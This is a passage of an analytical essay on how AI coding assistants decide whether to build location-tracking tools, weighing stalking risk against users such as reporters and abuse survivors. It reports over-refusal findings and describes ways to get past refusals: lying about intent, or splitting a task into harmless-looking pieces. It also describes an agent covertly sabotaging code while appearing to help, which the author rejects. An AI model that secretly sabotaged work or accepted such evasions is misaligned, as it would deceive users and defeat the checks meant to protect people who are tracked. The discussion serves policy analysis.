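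*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) includes a small test of how much a stated reason matters. The researchers wrote 24 dual-use requests, such as how to get into a locked iPhone, and gave each one to a model in three versions. In one version of the iPhone request, the user had forgotten the passcode to their own phone. In another, the phone was an ex's and the user wanted to read the messages. The third gave no reason.

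The model refused 17 of the 24 requests when the user gave a bad reason, 15 when the user gave no reason and 8 when the user gave a good one. The reasons made a difference, but the model still refused a third of the requests that came with a good reason and helped with seven that came with a bad one. It also refused users who gave no reason almost as often as those who admitted to a bad one. A user with a bad purpose could have more than halved the refusals with a one-sentence lie.

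This was an exploratory test of one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is tiny compared with the assistants most people use. The researchers also detected refusals by matching words, which can misclassify an answer that refuses and then helps. A leading model of late 2026 would surely be much better at noticing a bad purpose that the user admits to. Its advantage would be much smaller against a good lie, because a liar can send exactly the same words as an honest user.

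Other tests use finer gradations of intent. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) varies a money question across five levels, from budgeting a pay cheque, through keeping cash deposits below the reporting threshold, to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. This is a sensible way to test whether refusals become more common as the admitted purpose gets worse, but the task changes too, because budgeting and laundering involve different steps. A frightened mother and a stalker would need the same tracking script, so a model could do perfectly on the money questions and still be unable to tell the four users apart.

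Inference is still worth attempting, because some people do give themselves away, like the GeoSpy users who asked for help stalking specific women.

### Base rates

A search of millions of accounts for surveillance projects would flag mostly innocent users, and judging single requests has the same problem if bad purposes are rare. How serious the problem is depends on the base rate, the share of people making a given request who mean harm by it. In a made-up example, a judge (a model or a person) catches 90% of bad requests and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

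If 1 request in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 requests include 100 bad ones. The judge flags 90 of those, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Only about 1.8% of its flags are correct, and it flags about 56 good requests for each bad one.

If 1 request in 10 is bad, the same judge flags 9,000 bad requests and 4,500 good ones, so about 67% of its flags are correct. The judge is no better than before, and only the mix of people asking has changed.

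At the lower base rate, a judge that caught every bad request would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.8% to 2%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half its flags to be correct, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than one good request in 1,000, compared with 50 in 1,000 (5%) in the example.

The imaginary judge is roughly as accurate as some real models. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 got about 95% of both malicious and legitimate requests right, but half the requests in that test were malicious. With the same mix, about 95% of the imaginary judge's flags would be correct. A model can therefore score well in a test and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags in ordinary use.

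Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 people for *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, and 66.3% said an assistant had refused a request they considered legitimate. This is the share of people who reported at least one such refusal, not the share of requests wrongly refused, and nobody checked that the requests were legitimate. The respondents also disagreed about whether assistants should answer ambiguous everyday requests, so a company can't simply adopt its users' view of which ones to refuse.

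### A rule for when to decline

If 98% of a judge's flags are wrong, it may seem obvious that an assistant should ignore them. But that depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. A simple rule is to decline when

p × H × u > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the chance that the user will misuse the help, H is the harm if they do, and u is the share of that harm that the help adds, which is small if the user could easily have managed without it. B is the benefit to an honest user. The left side is the expected harm added by helping, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by declining.

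Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the harm from a misused tracking script is 1,000 times the benefit an honest user gets from one, and that the assistant's help accounts for a tenth of that harm. Then B is 1, H is 1,000 and u is 0.1.

- **1 bad request in 1,000:** the left side is 0.001 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the right side is 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The assistant should help.
- **1 bad request in 10:** the left side is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 10, and the right side is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The assistant should decline.

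With these values, the answer changes when about 1 request in 100 is bad.

At the lower base rate, 1.8% of the requests the judge flags are bad, so the left side of the rule is about 1.8 and the right side about 0.98. Under the rule, the assistant should decline all of them, even though 98% of the people it turns away are honest. But if its help accounts for only 3% of the harm (u = 0.03), which nobody could confidently rule out, the left side falls to about 0.5 and the assistant should help everyone whose request was flagged.

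Nobody has measured any of the four quantities for tracking scripts. AI companies could count the requests, but to find p they would also need to know what people did with the scripts. The nearest evidence may come from the Reddit forum about stalking, where Tabassum and colleagues found that about one in twelve of the questions they studied was abusive. That is close to the higher base rate, but such a forum probably attracts many more stalkers than a coding agent does. The count also leaves out any abusive questions whose intent didn't show.

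*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* didn't measure u. The harm, H, could range from a few unwanted messages to a murder. The benefit to an honest user, B, ranges from an afternoon saved for the reporter to, possibly, the survivor's life, so an average across honest users hides how much the survivor could lose from a refusal.

The rule also lets a benefit to one person cancel out harm to another. The ex-wife gains nothing when honest people get their scripts, and she never agreed to bear the risk. Someone who thinks this unfair can give H extra weight, but the rule doesn't determine how much.

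It is still useful for comparing requests. If the account belongs to a government ministry, H is close to zero and the assistant can help without knowing anything about the user. If it belongs to a private person who has recently moved, H and u are both probably high, so a much smaller chance of misuse justifies declining.

### Split tasks and changing purposes

The rule depends on the assistant being able to see what it is helping to build. A program that notices when a web page changes is useful to someone waiting for concert tickets, and one that guesses a photo's location could help a family sort its holiday pictures. Combined and used on one woman's account, they become the tracking script. A user could ask for each program on a different day or from a different assistant, and neither request would look harmful.

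*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes conversations in which an assistant helps with a series of small subtasks. In some versions, the assistant eventually refuses when the pattern "makes it clear enough" that the user is assembling the pieces for a harmful purpose. Fraud and impersonation often reach such a point because the user eventually needs a fake invoice or a message in someone else's name. A tracker built from public posts may never reach it, because the finished program could be identical to one that a small bakery uses to see what people are posting about it.

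Companies can look for patterns across an account's requests, as OpenAI did with Peer Review, but that works only if the user keeps coming back to the same company.

A purpose can also change once the program exists. Suppose a woman asks for the script so that she can follow her boyfriend's posts while he cycles across Europe, and he likes the idea. They break up in October, and the script is still running on her laptop in November. Even a perfect judge of intentions would have found nothing wrong when she asked, because she told the assistant the truth and meant no harm.

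By then the assistant can no longer ask what the script is for, and it can't control who copies it. If the woman had put her code online, a stalker could have downloaded it without asking the assistant for anything. So the p in the rule should be the chance that anyone ever misuses the program, which is higher than the chance that this user is lying today and even harder to estimate.

### ICEBlock and other apps for reporting immigration agents

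A developer who wanted a coding agent's help with an app for reporting immigration agents would have no reason to hide the app's purpose. Americans know what these apps are for but disagree about whether that purpose is legitimate.

Joshua Aaron, a software developer in Austin, Texas, released the iPhone app ICEBlock in April 2025. Users tapped a map to alert others to where they had seen Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026), from Aaron's lawsuit against federal officials, puts the number of users at about 20,000 in late June. CNN then ran a feature on the app, and by October more than a million people had signed up.

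In September 2025 a shooting at an ICE office in Dallas killed two detainees. On October 2 Apple removed ICEBlock and similar apps from its App Store. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, said her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app."

The main objection to the apps concerns agents' safety. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Apple that the apps put officers, their families and their operations at risk, and that the Dallas gunman had used ICEBlock to track agents before the attack. Officials also objected that ICEBlock helped people escape lawful arrest. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said it looked like obstruction of justice.

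In a July 2026 letter to Congress, Apple said it had removed ICEBlock from the App Store to protect agents' safety. It was responding partly to concerns from the Trump administration, according to *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents' safety* (Sellers, 2026). *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* (Tsai, 2025) notes that Apple already had a policy against apps in which drivers report drink-driving checkpoints, although Tsai doesn't believe either kind of app is illegal.

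The safety argument has some force regardless of what happened in Dallas, because nobody can vet a million users, and one of them may want to shoot an agent. Dallas is a weaker example than the committee suggests. According to Gadget Hacks, which credits the Associated Press, Aaron disputed the connection, saying the app's five-mile radius made it impractical for targeting a particular building. An attacker could also have found the ICE office without an app, because its location is fixed, though reports of agents nearby might have helped him choose a time.

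Aaron's side argues that people need to know where raids are happening to stay safe, including citizens and legal residents whom agents might stop because of how they look or speak. The app showed only what anyone on the street could see. It accepted no photos or videos, so it could not expose an agent's face. Aaron's lawyers also say that sharing such sightings is free speech. *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al*, from the civil liberties group FIRE, compares it to warning other drivers about a speed trap, which American courts have protected.

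FIRE's own case concerned two other tools. Eyes Up, an app by Mark Hodges of Indiana, archives videos of ICE operations and arranges them on a map. Apple removed it in October 2025 for "mean-spirited" content, a month after reviewing and approving it. Kae Rosado, who runs a jewellery business, started a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland" that grew to nearly 100,000 members. Facebook disabled the group after hearing from the Justice Department.

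The safety argument applies unevenly to these tools. Moderators review every Eyes Up video before it appears, so the app is much better for documenting what agents did than for finding them. A day's delay similarly makes a jet tracker less useful to someone waiting at the airport. But Eyes Up videos can show agents' faces, which ICEBlock's map could not. Someone worried about ambushes should therefore object more to ICEBlock, while someone worried about agents being harassed at home might object more to Eyes Up.

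Rosado's group also shows how little a coding agent might add. The group reached almost 100,000 people through an ordinary Facebook page, without new software.

Rosado and Hodges won in court. In April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials' statements about Apple and Facebook were "intimations of a threat", the Miami Herald reported, and in May he ordered the government to stop pressuring the companies. The government settled in November and the order became permanent, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

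Aaron's case is still open. The government argues in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that Apple applied its own guidelines and that officials are free to criticise an app. As of mid-November, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* showed no ruling on the motion to dismiss.

Both lawsuits are about whether officials may pressure a company. Neither would stop Apple from rejecting such an app for its own reasons, or an AI company from declining to help build one.

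The decision rule is not much help to that AI company. Both sides would count the shooting of an agent as a harm, and they could in principle agree on how likely it is. But if the app warns a family without legal status and they leave before agents arrive, Aaron's supporters would count that as part of B, the benefit to an honest user, while the officials who wanted the app gone would count it as part of H, the harm. The developer has already told the assistant truthfully what the app is for, so learning more about the developer would not settle which side is right.

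## How an assistant should handle a tracking request

The developer of ICEBlock was open about what the app was for. Most people who ask for a tracking tool say much less about their purpose, so an assistant has to base its decision mainly on the program they describe and its own company's rules.

### What users may build

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has unusually detailed rules on tracking. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors changes to companies' terms. Users may not track "a person or their property" without that person's consent, whether by location, online activity or the people they associate with. The ban covers live tracking and analysis of data collected earlier, so saving a woman's posts now and mapping them next year would also break it.

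The policy also forbids users to build or improve tools for the kinds of surveillance it prohibits, so a programmer who writes such a tool for somebody else breaks the rules even if they never run it. Anthropic permits tracking that people have agreed to, aggregated or anonymized analysis, and journalism.

Under a literal reading of Anthropic's policy, Jack Sweeney could not have used Claude to build ElonJet, because a jet is property. The exception for journalism doesn't clearly help a reporter who wants the same program, because it applies only if the work is "not used for the purposes prohibited above", and tracking people without their consent is one of those purposes. Anthropic presumably doesn't want to stop reporters from following an oligarch's plane, but Claude would have to infer that from the spirit of the policy.

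OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid users to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. Users also may not build facial recognition databases without consent or infer sensitive facts about people. OpenAI has no specific rule about writing tracking software, but its general rule on personal information would cover much of it.

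These two approaches give different results for public data. A plane's radio signal isn't private, so OpenAI's rule probably allows a jet alert that Anthropic's forbids. A woman's public posts aren't private either, but together they may reveal where she will be next Tuesday, which most people would call sensitive. OpenAI doesn't explain whether combining public facts makes them private, which is the question most tracking tools raise.

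Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, forbade tracking or monitoring people without their consent. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 more broadly barred users from violating a person's privacy. xAI's Grok was giving out home addresses by the end of 2025, so a written rule for users is weak evidence of what a model will do.

Governments may get different terms. OpenAI reviews and approves uses for national security, law enforcement and intelligence, and Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. An assistant could therefore get the same request from a police force with an agreement and from a private investigator without one.

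### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. Claude then chooses its response as a policy for all of them instead of guessing what one user intends. Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and the answer is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making the gas.

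According to Anthropic, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. Others are fine even if most of the people asking intend harm, because the damage they could do is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. The decision rule for tracking scripts weighs harm and benefit in much the same way, and it has the same weakness, since nobody knows how many of the people requesting these scripts are stalkers.

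Imagining a thousand people making the same request helps Claude choose what to build. If they all want a map of ships, hardly any of them need to know who is aboard a particular yacht. Claude can leave that out with almost no loss to honest users, even without knowing how many of the thousand are stalkers.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set a different rule for the company's models. If a user reveals an illicit purpose, the model should refuse, even if it would have given someone else the same information. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids helping, the model should assume the best and help. It should never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

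OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should answer if that is all the user says, but refuse if the user adds that they want to buy enough explosive to build it. The refusal withholds almost nothing, since anyone can look up the formula for the volume of a sphere. OpenAI says the model should refuse because helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

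A rule of refusing tracking scripts only when users show signs of harmful intent mostly catches people who are careless about what they say. An ex-husband who mentions that he is furious gets a refusal, but if he keeps quiet about it, he may get a program that he might not have been able to write himself.

The same document tells the model to help a user who uploads an alumni directory and wants the names, class years and phone numbers in a spreadsheet. OpenAI argues that the user already has the data and could convert it with many other tools. That argument is convincing for a single file, but it would be much less so if the user uploaded a directory, race results and a folder of photographs and wanted one record per person, because the combined record would be new.

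OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 29, 2026 version as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. A new part covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could help a model respond to a user who described a bitter break-up last week and asks for a location-tracking script today.

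OpenAI's approach in its Model Spec has probably not changed much. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Anthropic's constitution has some examples like this too, such as a user who says they want to whittle a knife to kill their sister. Tracking requests are usually harder to judge because people who want trackers rarely state a harmful purpose.

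### Safe completions

OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* had already proposed a way to rely less on intent. Older training taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how bad the request seemed. The new method scores the answer instead, once for safety and once for helpfulness, and multiplies the two scores. A dangerous answer scores little or nothing, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it also scores poorly. The model scores best by giving as much help as the safety rules allow.

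In one of the paper's examples, a user wants exact electrical details for setting off fireworks. An older model, o3, supplied them. GPT-5, which had the new training, withheld the figures but gave general safety advice and suggested where a legitimate user could get the rest.

OpenAI reported that the new method made models safer on dual-use requests and more helpful overall, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The company ran these comparisons itself. Its main dual-use examples were biology and cybersecurity, so the results don't show how well the method works for surveillance. Partial help can also go wrong. In the audit, ChatGPT declined to identify protesters but then outlined how a government would do it.

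Safe completions are also harder to apply to code. An explanation of chemistry can stop at general principles and still be useful, but a program either collects a woman's posts or it doesn't, and making the code vaguer would only break it. To answer a request for a tracker safely, an assistant usually has to design a different program that does what most honest users need but is of little use to a stalker.

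### Features an assistant can see

An assistant can learn quite a lot about a tracking tool without judging the person who wants it.

The most important feature of a tracking request is whether the target is a private person. A model may recognise a senator or a militia commander, or find them in the news. If it can't find any public role, it should assume the person is private, since wrongly treating a public figure as private is usually easier to correct than the reverse.

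An assistant can also see whether the tracking would be covert. Family location apps normally show people that they are sharing their position, while a program that reads someone's posts gives them no sign that it exists. Sometimes the user makes this plain by asking for a tool that keeps working after the target has blocked them, and a block is probably the clearest evidence an assistant will see that the target does not consent.

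The specification usually states how precise and how recent the location data will be. A street address from the last minute is enough to find somebody, but a country from the last month usually isn't. The assistant can also see whether the program links records to a name, which is often the hardest part of tracking a person and so the part where its help adds most.

A user can lie about having the target's consent, but the assistant doesn't have to take the user's word for it if the program asks the target directly. If a woman wants to follow her boyfriend's cycling trip, the tool could send him an invitation and start only when he accepts. An abusive husband may be able to force his wife to accept, or accept for her on a phone he controls, so the tool should also regularly remind her that sharing is on and let her stop it.

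These features show how much damage the program could do if the user's motive were bad. They don't reveal the motive itself, which is much harder for an assistant to judge.

| | Ship tracker | Jet alert | Tool that follows a named former partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private person | Rarely | Sometimes, through the owner | Yes |
| Covert | No, ships broadcast openly | Partly: owners know planes are trackable, but not who is watching | Almost always |
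| Precise and live | Yes | Yes, to the airport and the minute | Often precise enough to find her |
| Joined to a name | The ship's | Often the owner's | From the start |
| Consent | Seldom an issue | Usually absent | Absent unless she accepts an invitation |
| **Response** | Build | Ask about the plane, then often change the design | Decline and offer other help |

### Applying them to three requests

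An assistant should build the ship tracker without asking questions. Live positions are useful to port workers, sailors' families and reporters who follow the shadow fleet, and they reveal almost nothing about any one person on board. The main exception is a small private boat, especially one that somebody lives on, because its position is then their home address. A sensible default is to leave such boats out, as ShadowBroker does. A request to follow one particular yacht is more like the jet alert.

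For the jet alert, the assistant should ask which aircraft the user wants to track and how soon they need to know. Live alerts are fine for the user's own plane or an airliner with a relative on board. They are also justified for deportation flights, which reporters may need to follow as they happen.

A tracker for a billionaire's jet is better if it reports each flight a day late, as Sweeney did after Twitter changed its rules. Monthly totals of flights and fuel are better still if they meet the user's needs, because they also hide the jet's routine. Tracking a weekend pilot's Cessna is close to tracking the pilot, so the assistant should decline unless the pilot agrees.

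Under a literal reading of Anthropic's policy, Claude couldn't build the delayed version for a jet that an individual owns. I think that is too strict for very prominent people, because their flights can be a matter of public interest and a delay removes most of the danger. But Claude can't change the policy, so Anthropic would have to make the exception clearer.

The request to track a former partner is the easiest of the three to decide, because none of the safer designs would protect the person being tracked. Delayed location updates would still expose their routine, and less precise locations might still reveal where they have moved. The assistant should decline, whatever reason the user gives, unless the former partner can accept or reject the tracking.

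This is stricter than the approach Anthropic generally prefers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) favours good judgment over fixed rules in most cases, but allows for firm rules when mistakes would be very harmful or when the lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Both conditions apply here, and stalkers would learn to invent moving stories if these could persuade an assistant to build a tracker.

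A survivor who wants to know when her ex-husband comes to town would get the same refusal, so the assistant should offer her an alternative. It could build an incident log with dates and photographs for the police or a court. In many American states, it could also point her to VINE, a service that notifies victims when an offender leaves custody.

The assistant could even build her an alert by changing the design slightly. The program would search for her new address, which she types in, instead of her name. She would still get most of the benefit, because it would warn her if somebody published the address, but it would be almost useless to her ex-husband, who would have to know the address already to search for it.

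She still wouldn't get advance warning of his visits, which may be what she needs most. The parent whose daughter has left home would lose something too, although the police can ask phone companies and social networks for help in an emergency.

### Checks while an agent works

Over a few days, a coding agent reads the project's files, looks at sample data and tests the output, so it may learn that a program that sounded harmless in the first message has turned into something else.

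A user might ask for a program to collect public posts that mention a bakery, and the next day ask for a way to save the posts. The user might then replace the bakery's name with a woman's, add a map and ask for an alert whenever she seems to be near a certain street. A check on the first day would correctly have found nothing wrong, but by the last request the agent can see a private person's name in the settings and a history of her movements in the database.

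An agent should repeat the check when one of the visible features changes, such as when a user adds a person's name or turns a monthly summary into a live alert, rather than at every step. If each check wrongly stopped a legitimate project 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, 50 checks would interrupt about 39% of legitimate projects, while three would interrupt about 3%.

This also helps with users who split a task into innocent pieces and ask for each in a separate conversation. If an agent puts the pieces together, it sees all of them in one project. Users who can combine the pieces themselves avoid this check, but beginners, who gain the most from an agent, are the least likely to manage it.

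An agent can build limits into a tracking program that still apply after the agent has finished. A script for following a boyfriend's cycling trip could stop on the day he is due home and restart only if he accepts a new invitation, so it would not keep running if the couple later broke up. A programmer could delete this limit in a minute, but someone who never reads the code would probably have to ask an agent to do it, and the agent could then ask whether the boyfriend had agreed.

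An assistant can also do the tracking itself instead of writing a program for it, as when an agent checks a woman's accounts every morning and reports to her ex-husband. Anthropic's constitution treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that somebody else causes with its help, and compares the two to a locksmith who breaks into a house and one who teaches a lockpicking class. Unlike a finished program, though, the agent can stop when it notices what it is doing.

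Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page that predates the November policy, tells users not to have agents monitor people "without notification or consent". Under a literal reading, an ex-husband could comply just by telling his ex-wife that he was watching her, which would frighten her even more. The November policy requires consent, which is clearly the better rule.

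If a drone acts on Claude's output without human approval where people may be present, Anthropic also requires that a qualified person be able to watch it and stop it at any time. This would reduce the risk of collisions, but a stalker at the controls would meet the requirement, so preventing stalking still depends mainly on the ban on tracking people.

### Declining openly

An agent could secretly refuse to build a tracker by pretending to try and writing code that quietly fails or leaves out the important part. The user couldn't argue with a refusal they didn't know about, and a stalker might waste several days on the broken code.

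Secretly sabotaging a tracking tool is a bad idea. If an abuse survivor's alert silently failed, she would believe her address wasn't online when it might be. A reporter could publish something false because the assistant had deliberately put an error in the tool's matching code. Neither could appeal, because they would think the assistant had helped them. And if users learned that an assistant sometimes sabotages its work, they would have reason to doubt everything else it wrote, including hospital software.

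Askell and Carlsmith say honesty requires Claude never to try to create a false impression, including "through actions". This rules out delivering code that only looks finished.

A good refusal makes clear which part the assistant won't build and what it can do instead. It doesn't have to accuse anyone. When a request is usually innocent, Anthropic's constitution recommends acknowledging that the user is probably not malicious. The assistant should then stick to its refusal. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which the model says it can't help with a bomb but calculates the volume anyway, and counts this as a violation.

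Explaining a refusal might help a stalker rephrase the request. This matters less if the refusal depends on what the program does, because rewording won't be enough. He would have to remove the live location or the woman's name, and then he wouldn't have the tracker he wanted.

### People whom refusals would hurt

Reporters and survivors have good reason to worry about refusals. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. A reporter who can't check whether a militia commander has left the country may miss a story that would save lives.

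Judging the tool by its visible features should protect most reporters, whose targets are usually officials, companies, ships or planes. It works less well for a reporter investigating someone obscure, such as the driver who delivers a minister's bribes. The agent could still help search company records or put known events in order, without building a program that tracks the driver.

Companies could also check who some users are. Anthropic already lets people who work in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar programme could cover newsrooms and organisations that support victims of abuse, letting their staff run searches that the public can't. But many freelancers would struggle to qualify, and reporters in authoritarian countries might not want their names on a list of people who investigate the government. Few survivors would have time to apply during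 an emergency, so they would have to go through an organisation.

Anthropic tells Claude that it needn't act as the last line of defence, because there are other safeguards. This is a good reason to help readily with ship maps and delayed jet alerts, where a mistake will rarely be serious. It is less reassuring for a personal tracker, because the company's other safeguards can't detect the program once it is running on somebody's laptop.

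### Users who lie

Asking users about their intent seems pointless if a stalker can lie, and it may even teach him which lie works. OpenAI's Model Spec avoided this problem in 2025 by forbidding questions about intent as a test for refusal. Such questions also annoy honest people, who may feel under suspicion.

Questions about the program are much more useful. If a user says a jet alert is for their own company's three planes, the agent can write a program that accepts only those three. If they say a relative has agreed to share their location, the agent can add an invitation for the relative to accept. Honest users get what they asked for, and a user who lies gains very little because the tool doesn't do what they wanted.

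Questioning the user won't work when a false answer and a true one lead to the same program. A man can say that his ex-wife's car is his own and ask for an alert when it moves. The assistant could require access to the car's account or a code displayed on its dashboard, but he would pass the check if he still had access to whichever one it required. Anthropic's constitution suggests that someone who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. That is fair to Claude but doesn't make the woman safer, so the assistant should prefer designs that notify the person in the car.

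### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its maker can't monitor or ban them. Users can also train it to refuse less. If a hosted assistant declines to build a tracker, a determined user can switch to one of these models, so the refusal may seem to only inconvenience honest people.

For governments and skilled programmers, this is mostly right. Some of the people behind the surveillance projects that OpenAI disclosed were already using local models, and a refusal would not have delayed them for long.

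Many abusive partners tend to rely on ordinary phones and accounts and have little technical skill. They would have to choose a model, get it running on a suitable computer and put up with a less capable agent that is less likely to find its own mistakes. Some would manage it, but others would give up or still be trying weeks later, and that delay can matter a lot to a woman who has just moved.

The advantage of hosted assistants over local models will shrink as local models improve and become easier to install. A hosted assistant will then add a smaller share of the harm, so the decision rule may favour helping with requests that have large benefits for honest users. It is less likely to favour helping with a program that follows a named ex-wife, since honest users have very little need for one without her agreement.

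Another argument for refusing doesn't depend on the effects of refusing. Anthropic's constitution says it would be out of character for Claude to provide instructions for making a dangerous gas without hesitation, even if the user could get them elsewhere. Most people would think the same of a locksmith who opened a stranger's door because another locksmith nearby could do it. I find this argument persuasive in the clearest cases, but it is a poor reason to turn away a reporter or a survivor, who would also have to look elsewhere and might not find anything as good.
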